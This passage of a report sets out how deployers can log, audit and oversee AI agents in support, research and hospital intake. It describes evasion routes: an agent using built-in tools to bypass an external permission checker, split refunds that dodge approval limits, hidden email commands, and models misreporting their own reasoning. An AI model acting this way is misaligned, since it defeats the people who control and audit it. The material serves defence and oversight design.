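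A hospital could ask for terms that tie each side's liability more closely to what it controls. The vendor would pay for failures in the model, the platform and the log, up to a cap based on the possible injury instead of the fees. The hospital would pay for failures in the permissions it granted, the transfer rules it wrote and the nurse coverage it was supposed to provide. Both sides would need to know which part failed, and the vendor may hold most of the evidence. The contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over the complete record of a disputed call within a few days, including the model version, instructions and tool calls, and should treat missing entries as the vendor's failure unless it proves otherwise. A small clinic may not be able to get those terms from a large vendor, but it can still keep its own copy of the logs by exporting them daily.

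## What the three settings require of the same software

A clinic can export its vendor's logs every day and still be unable to settle a complaint, because the export contains only the fields the software wrote. Which fields matter most depends on whom an error harms, how soon, and who finds out. The cases suggest this comparison:

| | Customer support | Research assistance | Healthcare intake |
|---|---|---|---|
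| Who an error harms | The customer, or an account owner who never wrote in | Whoever relies on the result; sometimes people whose files the assistant opened | The patient, who may not be the caller |
| How soon | Minutes to days | Days to months, once someone acts on it | Hours for a missed emergency; perhaps years for a false diagnosis in the record |
| Can it be reversed? | Payments usually, exposed messages never | The text yes, a decision based on it not always | The record yes, an injury often not |
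| Who notices first | The customer or account owner | An outside expert, or nobody | A clinician who checks with the patient; otherwise the patient |
| Record that settles a dispute | Transcript, policy in force, tool calls, approvals | The passage behind each claim; the files opened | Recording or transcript, urgency rating, name of the clinician who took over |
| Human oversight that fits | Approval before large or irreversible actions; later review of the rest | Approval by a named person before anyone relies on the result | Live transfer for urgent symptoms; a clinician's check before the answers affect treatment |
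| What limits the record | Customers' personal and payment data | Employees' private questions; confidential files | Medical details; the voices of patients and relatives |

The row on who notices first should worry deployers most. Jake Moffatt, the Instagram account owners, the academic who read Deloitte's footnotes and the London patient with the false diagnosis all knew of the problem before the organisation admitted it. Public cases exaggerate this pattern, since a company that catches its own mistake rarely announces it. In the Boston trial the clinic caught errors within minutes, but only because a doctor watched every chat, which few support departments could afford.

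### Five shared requirements

In every setting, someone may later ask whether a person or the software acted. An employer needs to know whether an employee or Copilot chose to open a file, and a hospital needs to know whether a nurse or the agent wrote "no fever". The agent therefore needs its own identity, and each log entry needs a second field for the person the agent was acting for.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) extends this to agents that deal with other companies. Each agent holds a cryptographic key, and a certificate from its own organisation ties the key to that organisation and a role. The receiving organisation can also check whether the agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions. In a simulation, these checks stopped every attempt to swap the model secretly, while every attempt succeeded without them. A hospital could use such a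 check to learn that its vendor had changed the model, and would then have to restart its count of safe conversations. The checks do not protect against commands hidden in a customer's email.

Permissions have to be enforced outside the model because models differ in what they refuse. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models against eight attacks based on documented agent failures. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. When a program on a separate machine decided each tool call, under rules the agent could neither read nor change, no attack succeeded. In a separate banking test, the program also blocked one legitimate payment. The program protects only the calls that pass through it, and when an agent kept its own built-in tools, the model used those instead.

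A rule that applies to each call separately can also be too narrow. If refunds above $100 need approval, an agent could pay out $270 without approval by making three refunds of $90. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on individual calls from checks on the history of calls. A check on the history could add up the three refunds.

Instructions and sources need version numbers because both change. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a record that tracks versions of instructions, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, and ties each change to a person and a time. They imagine a health system whose assistant drafts visit notes, where staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. The staff need to know which version of the assistant and which template produced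 each note. In many organisations they would have to piece this together from vendor documents, settings and emails. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, see no established practice for versioning agents or detecting changes in their behaviour.

The fourth requirement is a log that can be used to answer the five audit questions, and the fifth is a working handover. Approval and handover steps can look complete on paper and still be weak. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes an agent that pauses for approval before it sends an email. The person who started the email approves it, and a language model judges when to ask for approval. That may be good enough for an email about an event, but a supervisor should approve a $240 refund, and ordinary code should compare the amount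 with the limit.

### Requirements particular to one setting

A support agent can change the account of someone who is not in the conversation, so it needs proof of identity from outside the chat, a way to undo changes, and a channel for affected people who never contacted it. A research assistant usually doesn't need to check identity itself, because the employees who use it have already logged in. An intake agent must check identity and distinguish the caller from the patient.

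A research assistant needs to link each statement to a source passage and keep a record of the searches whose results the report left out. A support agent should be able to show the source of a rule it quotes, but it rarely has to show that it considered contrary evidence.

Intake software has to check for signs of an emergency throughout the conversation, whatever the patient called about. Its log must show whether the patient answered "no" or was not asked. Any correction must reach everyone who received the wrong entry, and the hospital has to keep the record for years.

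The three settings can overlap. A customer may tell a gas supplier's billing agent that their kitchen smells of gas, and the agent then needs the same emergency rule as a hospital's agent. Deployers should choose requirements based on what the agent can affect, rather than which department bought it.

### Writing the entry before the action

Suppose the shop's agent again proposes the $240 refund. A program between the agent and the payment system could build the record like this:

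1. It writes down the proposed call, the agent's identity, the customer, and the versions of the model and instructions.
2. It checks the refund rule and writes down the rule's version and the result, "approval needed".
3. It holds the call until a supervisor decides, then writes down the supervisor's name and role, the decision, the time and the amount.
4. It sends the call and writes down what the payment system did.

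If the program crashed just after the payment, the log would still contain the first three entries, and the missing fourth would be a reason to check with the bank. A program that logged only completed calls would have no record of this payment.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a format with separate fields for the action the model proposed and the action that ran, so an investigator can see whether a detail such as the amount changed in between. The format also records the policy check, any human approval, the effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that had delegated the task.

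A deployer also has to decide what the agent does when the log is unavailable. A refund can wait, so the program should refuse to issue it. A copilot could keep answering from public documents. An intake agent should still transfer a patient with chest pain, and an employee should add the missing entry afterwards, marked as late.

### Making changes to the log visible

In a hash chain, a function *H* calculates the fingerprint *h* of each entry *e* from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

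*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The chain has two weak points. First, changing the last entry breaks no link, because nothing follows it. Bindschaedler and colleagues found in tests that the chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions and missed those at the last. They closed this gap by adding a combined fingerprint for every 100 entries. Second, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint from that point on. Digital signatures prevent this if that person cannot reach the signing key. Giving an outsider a copy of the latest fingerprint also helps, because a rewritten log will not match it.

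Bindschaedler and colleagues store these copies on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They acknowledge that companies that already trust a common auditor or timestamping service may not need a blockchain. A hospital and its vendor could instead send each other the latest fingerprint every hour.

A chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. To find missing actions, a deployer has to compare the log with a record that another system already keeps. This could be the payment provider's statement for refunds, or the telephone company's call list for intake calls. Research assistants are harder to check this way because the same vendor often keeps both records.

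Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the links, which seems to conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. One solution is to chain only a fingerprint of the text and store the text separately in encrypted form. Kodathala's system can then erase the text and keep the row without breaking the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not settle whether destroying keys counts as erasure under European privacy law.

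### What the log costs

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for Aegis, a program that checks each call and writes a signed, chained record. In a run of 1,000 calls, the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so customers would not notice the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks chosen for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At one tool call per errand, that rate would hold up about 15,600 of Klarna's 1.3 million monthly errands, so false alarms could be a far bigger problem than the delay.

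Bindschaedler and colleagues measured only about 48 microseconds per event, but that covers writing the entry on one machine, while the Aegis figure includes sending the call to another program, checking it and returning the answer. Each entry took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. If each of Klarna's errands produced ten events, the entries would fill less than 7 gigabytes a month, not counting the conversations themselves. Neither team measured a live support desk or hospital, but the time and storage needed could be much higher than these figures and still be small.

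The evidence on how far current agents fall short is less direct. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the 617, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model, like a password tool that accepts any email address. The researchers argue that such tools cannot produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not count missing log entries, and six open-source projects are weak evidence about the commercial software that shops and hospitals buy.

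Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing log from the text an agent wrote, if the software was set up for this beforehand. Nian and colleagues tested a method that puts a statistical mark in each agent's wording. In texts written by four to six agents, it traced 82% to 87% of the word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, it was right 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested. This could help identify which agent wrote a false paragraph in a research report. It could not establish whether a supervisor approved a refund, because the text would not contain the approval.

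### Linking several companies' records

An intake call can leave records with the telephone company, the agent's vendor, the model developer and the hospital. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies exchange signed pointers instead of whole logs. The vendor would send the hospital a signed reference to the vendor's log entry, along with the model version and a fingerprint of the content. If a patient complained, the hospital would know which entry to request and could check whether the vendor had changed it.

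The companies also have to agree on what counts as the same call. Suppose Maria's call about her father drops and she rings back. If the vendor counts two calls and the hospital counts one, every entry may be correct, but a search by call number could miss half the conversation. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows how a system can consistently apply an undocumented rule for which records belong together without producing any contradiction that would reveal the rule. In one of its examples, a system that raises the version number with every edit treats a reworded rule as a new one. Companies should therefore write down how they match records and test it on awkward cases, such as dropped calls and merged customer accounts.

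Some links are not covered by a contract. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents controlled by one organisation, agents of several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A hospital can require pointers from its vendor, but a shop whose agent bargains with a stranger's shopping agent probably cannot, so it should keep its own full record of the exchange.

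### How many conversations to read

Code can check every refund for a missing approval and every footnote for a citation to a document the software never opened. People therefore need to review samples only for errors that take judgement to recognise, such as a misleading answer about a late fee.

The arithmetic is the same as for AMIE's supervised chats. If an error occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 3,000 chosen at random has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. At three minutes each, this takes 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. The work may be worthwhile for Klarna, where the same error would affect about 1,300 errands a month. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they read, they need to read about 6,000 conversations for the same chance.

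A small clinic with 400 intake conversations a month has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the error in any given month, even if staff read every one. The clinic would learn more by pooling its results with other customers of the same vendor.

Targeted sampling can reduce the work enormously. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain the error, and a rule picks out the 2,000 customers who wrote again within two days. Suppose also that 60 of the errors are in this group:

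| Where reviewers look | Conversations | Errors | Number to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, at random | 100,000 | 100 | About 3,000 |
| Conversations the rule picks | 2,000 | 60 | About 100 |
| All the others | 98,000 | 40 | About 7,000 |

Targeting does better whenever the rule picks up a larger share of the errors than of the conversations. Here it picks up 60% of the errors and 2% of the conversations. A rule that picked up 2% of each would be no better than chance. The company doesn't know these shares in advance, and if it reads only what the rule picks, it will never see the other 40 errors. It should therefore also read a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate and discover what the rule misses.

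### Reviewers who stop reading

This arithmetic assumes attentive reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Hyrax describes a more revealing test by Anthropic, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. Although Anthropic published these results to justify giving the classifier more of the work, and approving code differs from approving refunds, the decline is steep enough to take seriously.

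Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures may not match those in a clinic.

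Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Correcting a wrong word is probably easier than doubting a confident recommendation. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice, which matters for intake because the missing symptom may be the important one.

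Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skill in the underlying work. For instance, a hospital could have its nurses continue to take some calls without the agent.

Asking for fewer approvals may help more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests can let more harmful actions through than one who gets five. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not a study of people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft wants to send reviewers only high-impact or uncertain actions. Impact seems the safer criterion, since a model's confidence can be misleading, as AMIE's was.

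The request should also explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In most of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in the others the user had seen a command without being told what it would do to their files. A supervisor should see "pay this customer $240; the limit is $100; the customer has had two refunds this month" rather than the name of a tool and a string of numbers.

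Software should also not treat past approvals as enough reason to give an agent more freedom. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or under time pressure, so an agent may gain freedom because its user has stopped reading the prompts. A manager can check for this by planting test cases. For example, a supervisor who handles 200 refund requests a week could be sent five invented ones that break the rules, to see whether the supervisor catches them. The software must block payment on any that the supervisor approves.

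### Actions without reasons

A log of actions may not explain why an agent acted. Ojewale and colleagues concede that their audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and some developers' contracts may forbid logging it. The second Singapore Consensus recommends keeping the reasoning.

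The disagreement matters less for accountability than it seems, since even a full record of the model's reasoning would not have settled the question of the $240 refund. Knowing why the agent acted matters for repairing it, but its written reasoning is an unreliable guide because models can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

Rerunning the case is often more useful than relying on the model's explanation. With the stored inputs, instructions and model version, a hospital could run Maria's call 50 times, replace "shivering" with "fever", run it another 50 times, and compare how often the agent transfers her to a nurse to see whether the wording changed the outcome. Rerunning works only as long as the vendor keeps the old model available. People's decisions need a different approach. A nurse who lowers an urgency rating should write down why, because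 investigators may later ask whether that judgement was reasonable.

### One core format with three profiles

A single standard for all three settings would need one retention period and one set of fields. A period long enough for patients' claims would mean keeping employees' private questions for years. Ojewale and colleagues avoid this by proposing a small core of fields for every event, with extra requirements for each sector, which they call profiles. The core includes an identifier, the time, the system, who acted, the type of event, the model and deployment, and the fingerprints. Nian and colleagues point out that the proposed events cover a model's training, deployment and monitoring, but not tool calls, retries or delegation. An agent's log would need to record those as well, for instance in the format Bindschaedler and colleagues use.

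Profiles for the three settings might look like this:

| Setting | Fields added to the core | Rule that code could check |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Amount, policy version, approver's role | No refund above $100 without an earlier approval |
| Research | Saved source, passage, searches the report did not use | No citation to a document the software did not open |
| Intake | Caller, patient, urgency rating, "not asked" | No urgent call closed until a named nurse has accepted it |

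Vendors and buyers may wrongly treat the core as sufficient. A hospital that bought an agent designed for shops could have a complete, signed log with nowhere to record that the agent never asked about fever. Before signing the contract, buyers should ask the vendor for a sample log of a difficult call and check whether a nurse who was not on the call can tell from it what happened.
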